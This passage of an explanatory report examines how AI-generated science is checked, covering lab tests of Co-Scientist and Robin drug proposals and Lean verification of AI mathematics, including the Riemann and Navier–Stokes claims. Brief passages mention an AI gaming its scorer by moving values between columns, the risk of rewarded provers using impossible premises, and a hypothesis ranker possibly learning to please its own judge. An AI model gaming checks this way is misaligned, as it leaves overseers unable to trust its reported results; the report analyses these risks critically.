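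Ding and colleagues also looked at nine systems that use their own results to decide what to do next without human direction. Seven of them only reran experiments mechanically, and the developers of an eighth claimed validation without an outside check. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents, had external validation built into its loop. The survey's sample is small, and its two coders agreed less often about autonomy than about released files, so the exact split is uncertain.

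External validation in this sense means checking the system's conclusions, while it works, against something outside it, such as a physical measurement. It does not require another laboratory to repeat the finding, so the survey's figures do not measure how many AI-generated findings an independent group has replicated.

The other studies do not provide a replication rate either. Beel and colleagues were independent of Sakana AI, but they tested its system on a new topic rather than repeating one of its published findings. One of CodeScientist's developers did the larger reruns, and Edison Scientific and its collaborators did most of the checking for Kosmos. Calculating a replication rate would require a list of AI-generated findings that independent groups had tried to repeat, including the failed attempts. If groups reported only their successes, the rate would be too high.

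## Laboratory tests of AI-proposed hypotheses

A hypothesis generator produces a prediction and reasons to believe it, but no reported finding to replicate, so the first real check is often a wet-lab test, a physical experiment on cells, molecules or organisms. If the prediction is about a drug, a positive result, or hit, is evidence that the drug does what the system predicted, at least in that experiment, but much weaker evidence that the system is good at choosing drugs. Judging that also requires knowing how often drugs chosen in other ways succeed in the same experiment.

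In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, both with laboratory results.

### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that all run on the language model Gemini 2.0 with different instructions. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. A generation agent then searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts. A reflection agent reviews them, discards those with obvious flaws, looks up papers relevant to the rest, and splits each hypothesis into assumptions that it can check separately.

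A ranking agent then runs a tournament, pairing up hypotheses, usually similar ones, and picking the better of the two. Before it judges the leading hypotheses, it simulates a multi-turn debate about their novelty, correctness and testability. An evolution agent combines or rewrites the leaders, and the new versions enter later matches. Another agent summarizes recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. Most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026).

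The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts with 1,200 points, gains points when it wins and loses points when it loses. In the standard Elo system, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A hypothesis with a lead of 400 points should therefore win about 91% of its matches. In chess, the rules decide who has won. In Co-Scientist, a language model decides, so a high rating means that the model tends to prefer the hypothesis. If every hypothesis in the tournament is false, one of them will still finish first.

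Across 203 research goals, the system's later hypotheses had higher ratings than its earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign of improving quality. But feedback from earlier matches shaped the later hypotheses, so the ratings could also have risen if the system only got better at scoring well with its own judge.

The team therefore asked human experts to compare the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4. Random ranking would average 2.5, though, and with 11 goals it would average 2.36 or better about 39% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues say that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

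Some of the internal checks seem to help. For example, giving the reflection agent a search tool stopped the system from inventing hypotheses that looked new but were implausible. This is a reason to expect fewer bad ideas among the top-ranked hypotheses. To find out whether rank predicts success, researchers would have to test high-ranked and low-ranked hypotheses in the same experiment. The Stanford study of research ideas did something similar with ratings from human experts, and found that early scores poorly predicted which ideas would work.

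### Leukaemia drugs in cell lines

Co-Scientist's first laboratory test was in drug repurposing, finding new uses for existing drugs. The team gave it a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, then focused on acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked AML proposals to test, favouring drugs that act on several disease pathways at once and for which laboratory work already suggested a link to AML.

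The researchers then treated leukaemia cells with each drug at a range of doses. Their main measure was the IC50, the concentration that cuts growth by half, so a lower figure means a more potent drug. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin worked, but pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Binimetinib had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar (nM, billionths of a mole per litre) in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. It took a much higher dose to affect TK6, a non-leukaemia control line.

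The result of three successes out of five reflects the oncologists' judgment as well as Co-Scientist's output, because the oncologists picked the five drugs after reading the system's reasons. Nobody tested the other 25 proposals or any drugs from further down the list. The team also did not test drugs that oncologists had chosen without the system. That comparison matters because the three successful drugs already had some evidence behind them, so an expert with a search engine might have found them too.

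In a harder test, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML and gave the system no human feedback while it worked. Experts again chose which proposals to test, selecting nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect on the one cell line for which the article describes their results. KIRA6, which blocks a protein involved in the cell's response to stress, gave mixed results.

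| Cell line | KIRA6 IC50 (nM) | IC50 in control cells ÷ IC50 in this line |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.25 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | 0.21 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | 0.10 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | 1 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control cells, which might allow a dose that harms the cancer but spares healthy tissue. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, so a dose that halved their growth would have harmed the control cells more. The team suggests that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. This new hypothesis is reasonable, but they formed it after seeing which line responded and would need to test it on other lines of that type. One control line is also a poor substitute for the many kinds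 of healthy cell in a patient's bone marrow.

Google shared an early version of this research in 2025. The *Nature* article adds tests of seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist proposed. The aim was synergy, where drugs achieve more together than their separate effects would suggest. Whether a combination counts as synergistic depends on the rule used to calculate the expected effect. Suppose one drug stops 40% of growth and another stops 50%. Under the "highest single agent" rule, the expected effect of the pair is 50%, the effect of the better drug alone. Under the Bliss rule, which is based on the assumption that the drugs act independently, it is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 70%. A pair that stops 60% of growth is therefore synergistic under the first rule and antagonistic under the second. The team used both rules for a three-drug combination and a third, dose-based method for a two-drug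 combination.

In MOLM-13 cells, the combinations were mostly synergistic. In KG-1a cells, which resist chemotherapy, some were synergistic and others antagonistic. Gottweis and colleagues conclude that Co-Scientist can find good combinations without large-scale screening. To support this, they would need to show that its combinations work better than others, because MOLM-13 cells might respond well to many pairs of cancer drugs. The article describes these tests only in the two leukaemia lines. Synergy against cancer cells is of little use if the combination is equally toxic to healthy cells.

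### Liver scarring in organoids

Co-Scientist's liver work included a small comparison with a human expert. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested possible treatments for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after long-term damage. They worked in the Stanford laboratory of the geneticist Gary Peltz, using liver organoids, which are tiny clusters of tissue grown from human stem cells. The organoids contain several kinds of liver cell and have some of the liver's structure. A protein called TGFβ makes them produce thick fibres of collagen, as a scarred liver does. The researchers had engineered the collagen-producing cells to glow so they could track the scarring over several days.

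They asked Co-Scientist about epigenomic changes, which alter how active genes are without changing the genes themselves. It suggested three types of protein to target with drugs. Peltz chose two more from the literature.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Reduced scarring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | Yes, all three |
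| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No, and it was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No |

The experiment compared five targets using seven drugs, but Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes it as a comparison of five drugs, in which two of the system's three picks worked and neither of Peltz's did.

A difference this large could easily be luck. If two of the five targets were going to work no matter who chose them, Co-Scientist, which chose three, would get both successes 30% of the time (3 of the 10 possible pairs). Of the individual drugs, four of Co-Scientist's five worked and neither of Peltz's two did, which would happen by chance about 14% of the time (5/35). But three of those four successful drugs hit the same target, so they are not independent evidence that the system chooses well.

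The comparison also had only one human expert, Peltz, who knew which choices were his and whose laboratory ran the tests. He co-authored both the liver study and the Co-Scientist paper. Gottweis and colleagues write that experts selected the system's three choices from its top-ranked hypotheses, so people may have filtered those too. In a fairer comparison, several specialists would name their best targets, a simple literature search would add others, and whoever measured the scarring would not know where each target came from.

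The results for the drugs themselves are stronger. Each measurement of scarring with the HDAC and BRD4 drugs used at least three batches of organoids, with more than 30 organoids per treatment. Three other drugs with known effects on scarring also worked, which shows that the test can detect a useful drug.

However, the team added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment shows that vorinostat can prevent scarring in an organoid. Many patients would need a drug that stops or reverses existing scarring. The cell types the researchers identified also did not include immune cells, which may be involved in the disease.

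Guan and colleagues also report that vorinostat reduced TGFβ-induced changes in DNA packaging by 91%. This does not mean that the drug removed 91% of the scarring.

### Robin and a disease of the retina

The AI system Robin uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how FutureHouse applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible blindness.

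1. Robin's literature agent reviewed research on the disease. The system then proposed a strategy of boosting phagocytosis, or the engulfing of material, in the retinal pigment epithelium. Cells in this layer clear away worn-out parts of the eye's light-sensitive cells.
2. A second agent assessed molecules that might do this, and people tested ten of them on cultured cells. Robin's data-analysis agent found that one, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. It blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
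3. Robin suggested RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, to find out why. After people had run the experiment, the agent reported that Y-27632 had raised the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of the cell.
4. Robin used the first results to propose more drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

Robin also proposed KL001, an experimental drug that affects the cells' daily rhythm. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists it as a second hit. Ghareeb (2026) says in *Robin* that the work included validation in primary human retinal cells. These cells come directly from human tissue and tend to resemble it more closely than cells that have spent years in culture.

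People chose the disease and carried out all the physical experiments. In their original announcement, Rodriques and colleagues credited Robin with every hypothesis, choice of experiment, data analysis and main-text figure, and called the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". The abstract of the *Nature* paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), instead calls the approach "semi-autonomous". Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's data analyses.

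Robin analyzes the same data several times and combines the results into a consensus. Like Kosmos's repeated checks, this guards against an odd choice in one piece of code but not against a mislabelled sample.

The first hit alone would be weak evidence. If none of the ten molecules worked and each had a 5% chance of appearing to, there would be a 40% chance that at least one appeared to work (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Ripasudil, a second drug that blocks the same enzyme, had a similar effect, which makes luck a much less likely explanation. It is weaker evidence that Robin is good at choosing drugs, because a pharmacologist who had just seen one ROCK inhibitor work would probably try others, starting with any that doctors already use in the eye.

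The ABCA1 result is more tentative. RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes, and a drug may change many of them. ABCA1 might cause the increase in phagocytosis, result from it, or be unrelated to it. Researchers could find out by disabling the gene and checking whether the drug still increases phagocytosis. The sequencing experiment also tested Y-27632, so the finding may not apply to ripasudil.

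Robin's choices might be compared with the results of earlier screens. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform Reveals Inducers of Photoreceptor Outer Segments Phagocytosis*, screened compounds for the same effect in the same type of cell. *Epithelial phenotype restoring drugs suppress macular degeneration phenotypes in an iPSC model* reports a large screen that found two candidate drugs for the disease by looking for other effects. Since unguided screens can also find candidates, Robin's advantage would have to be that it finds more of them per compound tested.

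A simple literature search would be another useful comparison. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had already linked the drug to reduced inflammation in retinal pigment cells, though not to phagocytosis.

### What the hit rates can show

The table sets out the results with exact 95% confidence intervals, and a comparison that would make each one easier to interpret.

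| Test | Hits | 95% interval | Useful comparison in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, drugs with earlier evidence | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% | Drugs that oncologists or a simple search would choose |
| Leukaemia, drugs without earlier evidence | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | Random drugs from the same list |
| Liver scarring, targets | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% | Targets that several specialists would choose |
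| Robin, first round | 1 named hit of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | Compounds from an unguided screen |

How impressive the first result is depends on how many comparable drugs would also have passed the leukaemia test. If 10% would have passed, a random set of five would contain three or more hits less than 1% of the time. That chance rises to 16% if 30% would have passed, and to 50% if half would have. The true pass rate could well be towards the upper end of this range, because many cancer drugs kill fast-growing cells in a dish and the oncologists were choosing drugs that already had a plausible link to leukaemia.

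Gottweis and colleagues argue that large-scale laboratory validation is infeasible because experiments take so much time and money. This is a good reason not to test 30 drugs in animals. It is less convincing for cell experiments, because researchers often use them to screen many compounds and the team describes its methods as intentionally straightforward.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 60% and 30%, researchers would need to test about 42 AI-chosen drugs and 42 random ones. Five per group would be too few, because even if three of the AI-chosen drugs worked and none of the random ones did, a result at least that favourable to the AI would occur by chance 8% of the time.

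Independent commentary has focused more on the systems' scope than on their hit rates. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine wrote the commentary that accompanied the two papers in *Nature*. According to Clinical Laboratory International, he sees the systems as a sign that AI is becoming part of every stage of laboratory research. In his view, they build on earlier work in autonomous chemistry and protein design but go further by connecting hypothesis generation with the analysis of experimental data. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* (2026) credits the Google team with using Co-Scientist to generate hypotheses about new uses for approved drugs. Both assessments could be right even if the drugs Co-Scientist proposed succeeded no more often than those an oncologist chose.

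A system could also be useful without a better hit rate. If it produced a list as good as an expert's in two days, a laboratory could start work sooner, and a specialist could get ideas from outside their own field. FutureHouse says its small team went from the concept of Robin to a submitted paper in two and a half months. But a claim to save time also needs a comparison, such as how long a similar team would take without the system.

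### From cells to patients

A drug that works in a dish still needs testing in animals and people. Animal studies test whether it reaches the right organ at a tolerable dose and how it affects the rest of the body. Human trials usually test first for safety (phase I), then for signs of benefit (phase II), and finally against a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group (phase III). Repurposed drugs can sometimes skip part of the early safety work, but trials must still show that they help against the new disease.

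Passing a cell experiment is weak evidence that a drug will help patients. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of candidate drugs would help patients, and that the experiment passes 80% of these and 20% of the rest. Only about 4% of the drugs that pass would help patients. This problem is well known in liver disease, where Guan and colleagues note that many drugs looked promising in preclinical work and then failed in trials because they were unsafe or ineffective.

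Results from different stages of testing can also conflict. Peltz chose EZH2 partly because drugs against it had reduced liver scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment, yet the one he tested failed in his human organoids. The mouse results may not apply to people, or the organoids may lack something the drug needs to work. Until researchers know which, the drug's failure in this one model is not strong evidence that EZH2 was a bad choice.

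| Candidate | Proposed use | Evidence in these studies | Wider status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binimetinib | Leukaemia | Cell lines | Approved for melanoma; weak alone in an earlier phase II leukaemia trial |
| Pacritinib, cerivastatin | Leukaemia | Cell lines | From a list of approved drugs |
| KIRA6 | Leukaemia | Cell lines | No previous laboratory evidence against this cancer |
| Seven combinations | Leukaemia | Two cell lines | Mixed results in one of the lines |
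| Vorinostat | Liver scarring | Human organoids | Approved for a cancer |
| BRD4 inhibitors | Liver scarring | Human organoids | Not yet shown to help patients with this disease |
| Ripasudil | Macular degeneration | Cultured retinal cells | In use for glaucoma |
| KL001 | Macular degeneration | Cultured retinal cells | Never used in people, according to FutureHouse |

A limited search in early October 2026 found no later animal studies or trials that tested these proposals.

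Even an approved drug can be hard to repurpose. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle damage in some patients. Enough ripasudil would have to reach the retina, at the back of the eye, whereas glaucoma drugs like it generally act at the front.

Binimetinib is the only candidate for which Gottweis and colleagues describe a trial in the proposed disease. On its own, it had done little for patients with RAS-mutated leukaemia that had come back or resisted several earlier treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it as part of the first treatment instead, when the disease might respond differently. But when the team later asked which patients might suit the drug, the system selected frail people who had already had many treatments, on the grounds that binimetinib avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal medicines. That may make the drug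 safer for these patients, but they closely resemble the group it had done little for.

The developers do not claim to have found treatments. Gottweis and colleagues call their cell experiments a "viability check" and warn that success there does not guarantee success in an animal or a patient. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on both papers, the Robin team also says its candidates need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The caption to the Co-Scientist article's opening figure is less careful. It states that laboratory experiments verified all the system's hypotheses, although the article reports that two of the first five leukaemia drugs failed, as did one of the three liver targets.

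The third test of Co-Scientist, on how bacteria exchange genes, differed from the first two because a laboratory already had the answer but had not yet published it.

### Learning from a literature of successes

Both systems get most of their ideas from published research, and scientists publish successes more readily than failures. This makes ineffective drugs look better than they are, even if every published experiment is accurate.

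Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs for a disease work. An experiment gives a positive result for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. If one laboratory tests each drug, 80 effective and 45 ineffective drugs get a positive result, so 64% of the drugs with a positive result work. Now suppose five laboratories test each drug and publish only their positive results. Almost all of the 100 effective drugs get at least one positive paper, but so do about 204 of the 900 ineffective ones (1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%). A system that looks for drugs with a supporting paper would then be right only 33% of the time.

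The number of positive papers would still be a clue, but without the failures nobody could tell whether one success came from one attempt or from five. If the laboratories published everything, the system could require at least three positive results out of five. About 94 effective drugs and one ineffective drug would pass, so about 99% of the drugs that passed would be effective.

Unpublished failures can make an old idea look new. If three laboratories test a drug, see no effect and don't publish the result, a literature search won't find those tests. A hypothesis generator that rewards novelty may then rank the idea highly because the failures are missing from the literature. Debates between AI agents can't correct this, because all the agents have access to the same incomplete literature.

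Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations. The system also relies on open-access papers, so it may miss important work behind paywalls, and it can repeat errors from studies that nobody has managed to reproduce. Gottweis and colleagues propose agents that trace each claim to a specific figure or dataset in its source. This would help with unreliable papers but could not recover unpublished experiments. Clinical Laboratory International reports that both *Nature* papers call for better access to negative results.

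Human experts learn from the same literature, and Peltz may have been misled by positive mouse studies when he chose EZH2. But experts also hear about failures from colleagues and remember their own. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* similarly argues that language models are trained on a great deal of written science but lack the unwritten craft that scientists acquire through years of practice and failure. It suggests that laboratories write some of this knowledge down as instructions for their agents. The instructions could include a list of drugs the laboratory has tried without success.

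The tests of Co-Scientist have already added negative results to the public record, where future systems can find them. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not work against the leukaemia cells tested, and drugs targeting DNMT1, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4 did not prevent scarring in the organoids tested.

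## Checking AI-written mathematics by experts and by machine

A mathematical proof should contain everything that supports its conclusion, so a checker who follows every step can settle whether the conclusion holds without experiments or new data. Until recently, the checker was nearly always another mathematician, who might get tired or skip a step that looked routine. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used one called Lean to support claims about some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

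### How Lean checks a proof

For example, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes one line on paper. The numbers are 2m and 2k, so their sum is 2(m + k). In Lean, the author first writes the claim as code, with "even" defined as twice some whole number, and then proves it in three steps.

1. The author uses the assumption that a and b are even to obtain whole numbers m and k, with a = 2m and b = 2k.
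2. The author proposes m + k as the number whose double is a + b.
3. The author shows that 2m + 2k = 2(m + k) by citing the distributive law, which is already in Lean's library.

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the author writes m − k by mistake in the second step, the third step fails and Lean rejects the proof. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign on page 90 of a manuscript, but the kernel checks every step in the same way, however long the proof is.

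The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, presents this kind of checking as a way around the unreliability that otherwise limits the use of language models in mathematical research. A bug in the kernel could still cause it to accept an invalid step, so careful checkers also run the proof through a second, separately written kernel.

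Lean's false positive rate is close to zero, so a pass is strong evidence that a proof is sound, even if most attempts fail. Suppose that only 1% of a model's proofs are sound and that a check passes 80% of those. If the check is an expert who also passes 10% of the unsound proofs, only about 7% of the proofs that pass will be sound. If the check passes just 0.01% of the unsound proofs, about 99% will be. Failed attempts also matter less than they do in a laboratory, where one hit among a hundred tries may be luck, because a formal proof is no less valid after thousands of failures.

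### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. People have to check that this is the statement they care about.

In a thread on Lean Zulip (2024), the forum for Lean users, Huajian Xin reported a mistake in miniF2F, a collection of formal problems for testing AI systems. The premise of one theorem should have been (3 * n) % 11 = 2, which means that 3n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. This correct premise implies that n leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11, since 3 × 8 = 24 = 2 × 11 + 2.

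Suppose someone swaps the 11 and the 2 in the premise and also writes down the wrong answer:

```
theorem wrong (n : ℕ) (h : (3 * n) % 2 = 11) : n % 11 = 5 := by omega
```

The premise follows the letter h, the conclusion is n % 11 = 5, and `omega` is an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic. Lean accepts the theorem. The premise now requires 3n to leave a remainder of 11 when divided by 2, but that remainder can only be 0 or 1, so no number meets the condition. Any claim about all the members of an empty set is true, so Lean would also accept a remainder of 4 or 7 in the conclusion. The proof is valid, but the theorem has nothing to do with the original problem.

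Anyone who tries n = 8 will notice that the premise fails, but the premise of a research-level theorem may rest on dozens of definitions, and the contradiction may be much harder to see. Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied from a paper can change meaning. The Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's library of formally stated open problems, invites contributors to correct statements that don't match the original conjecture.

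This problem is more pressing with AI systems. If developers reward a system for any proof that Lean accepts, the easiest way for it to succeed is to use an impossible premise. Similarly, the easiest way for the AI-Researcher program to succeed was to game its scorer by moving values between columns.

Lean also lets authors leave things unproved. The table lists the main ways a file can pass without proving what its author claims.

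| What the file contains | Why Lean does not reject it | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The word `sorry` in place of a step | Authors may leave gaps while they work, and Lean only prints a warning | Search for the word |
| An extra axiom | Lean accepts every axiom without proof | List the theorem's axioms with the command `#print axioms` |
| A step settled by `native_decide` | Lean trusts the output of compiled code, which the kernel does not recheck | List the axioms |
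| An impossible premise | Every step is valid | Look for an example that meets the premise |
| A definition with an unexpected meaning | Every step is valid | Read the definitions and test them on known cases |

A program can find the first three. Quartz (2026) reported that an OpenAI release of ten results in August had a "sorry" count of zero and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. A zero count alone doesn't show that, because an author could state a missing step as an axiom without raising the count. Finding the last two problems usually requires someone who knows the subject.

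Even when a paper's formal proof in Lean is correct, the argument in the manuscript may have a gap, or the manuscript may claim more than the Lean file proves.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A claim from November 2026 shows how outsiders can check a statement well. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased version of the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The formal proof has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read.

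According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organizations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified the statement and the proof the next day. Two independent tools first confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and other programs then checked the exported proof. Because the statement was already in Mathlib, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. People had to trust that short statement, the definitions it relies on and the checking programs, but not the 17 million lines.

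The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general version, which needs its own check.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct, although he didn't fully understand it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". An expert could hardly be so confident in a conventional proof without following the argument.

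### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI had announced a solution to another famous problem on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof describes a flow that doesn't, because its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. According to the company's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in a blog post with the same title, the AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

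Clay's description of the Navier–Stokes problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, a flow can break down under a smooth outside force of the prover's choosing. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims its agents proved C and D. Either proof would meet Clay's description, but neither would settle whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. A reader who knows only that an AI "solved Navier–Stokes" could easily think it had settled that question too.

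Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that stronger result on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann announcement. Their paper depends on a numerical certificate, a record of computed values that others can check. Hindustan Times reports that they had not yet released the certificate. A second explainer, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, adds that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. Doubts about this paper don't apply to OpenAI's proof, although both concern the same equations.

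Mathematicians who spoke to NPR in September believed OpenAI's 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence, but the magazine's own verdict was conditional on further scrutiny.

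The official status of the Navier-Stokes problem had barely changed by December. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), from 11 September, says the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, still refers to "claims". UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided whether to award $1 million*, relaying a BBC report, says that people had not yet verified OpenAI's proof with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

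This caution does not mean that anyone has found an error. Port explains in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that, under Clay's rules, a solution must appear in a peer-reviewed journal and then win general acceptance over two years. Even a perfect proof from September could not have won the prize by December, and OpenAI has said that it will not seek the prize. Clay's December update also distinguishes correctness from "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and a Lean check can establish only correctness.

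### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August, OpenAI released ten results, each with a formal proof in Lean, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises formal versions of "many" of the proofs, with more to follow.

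The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which may include a main result, alternative proofs and consequences. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a formal proof and about 216 do not. The share of manuscripts with a formal proof could be quite different, because a Lean proof of the main result does not necessarily cover the other manuscripts in its family.

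OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that some without a formal proof could contain errors. A representative said that it had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on Retraction Watch. It is unclear what full verification meant for a result without a Lean proof. A human expert might have read every step, or another language model might have approved the argument, and these checks would deserve very different levels of trust.

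OpenAI made its first withdrawals within a day, removing three manuscripts. A wrong sign invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two relied on the same construction. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

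The 17 withdrawn or revised papers make up 2.4% of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, since nobody could have checked 722 research papers in a day.

Mathematicians who have looked at the manuscripts disagree about them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worries most about those without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he read cited other authors better. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. These reactions are based on small selections of papers, so they can't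 be used to estimate an error rate.

The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. When Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". A chatbot's verdict is weak evidence for or against a proof.

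Alex Townsend of Cornell University argues that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. This would have saved readers some effort, because a proof that nobody has read or formalized is little more than a promising claim. The argument for releasing everything is that specialists may find errors faster than the company could, and a flawed proof may still contain a useful idea. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, which is a sensible way to treat the unformalized ones.

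A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found the answers in old papers (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

### Successes out of how many attempts?

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. The 372 families come to about 9% of that number, but this is not a success rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish and nobody has confirmed all the results. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians can't tell which kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

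Testing a model on a list of problems fixed in advance would give a clearer measure of its success rate. Suppose an outside group chose 68 open problems, gave a model a fixed computing budget and found that it solved two. Readers would then know that the model had tried 68 problems and solved about 3% of them.

First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, used ten research-level problems that the people who posed them had already solved. As in a shadow evaluation, the people best placed to judge an AI's answer had worked on the same question. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review, because each problem requires a complete argument in a specialized field rather than a short answer that a program can compare with a key.

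### What each kind of check costs

Formalizing a proof used to be so laborious that few mathematicians attempted it. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026), a post on a training company's blog, cites a historical figure of 40 hours per textbook page. At that rate, formalizing the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript would take 6,640 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, whereas OpenAI reported that it took 17 hours.

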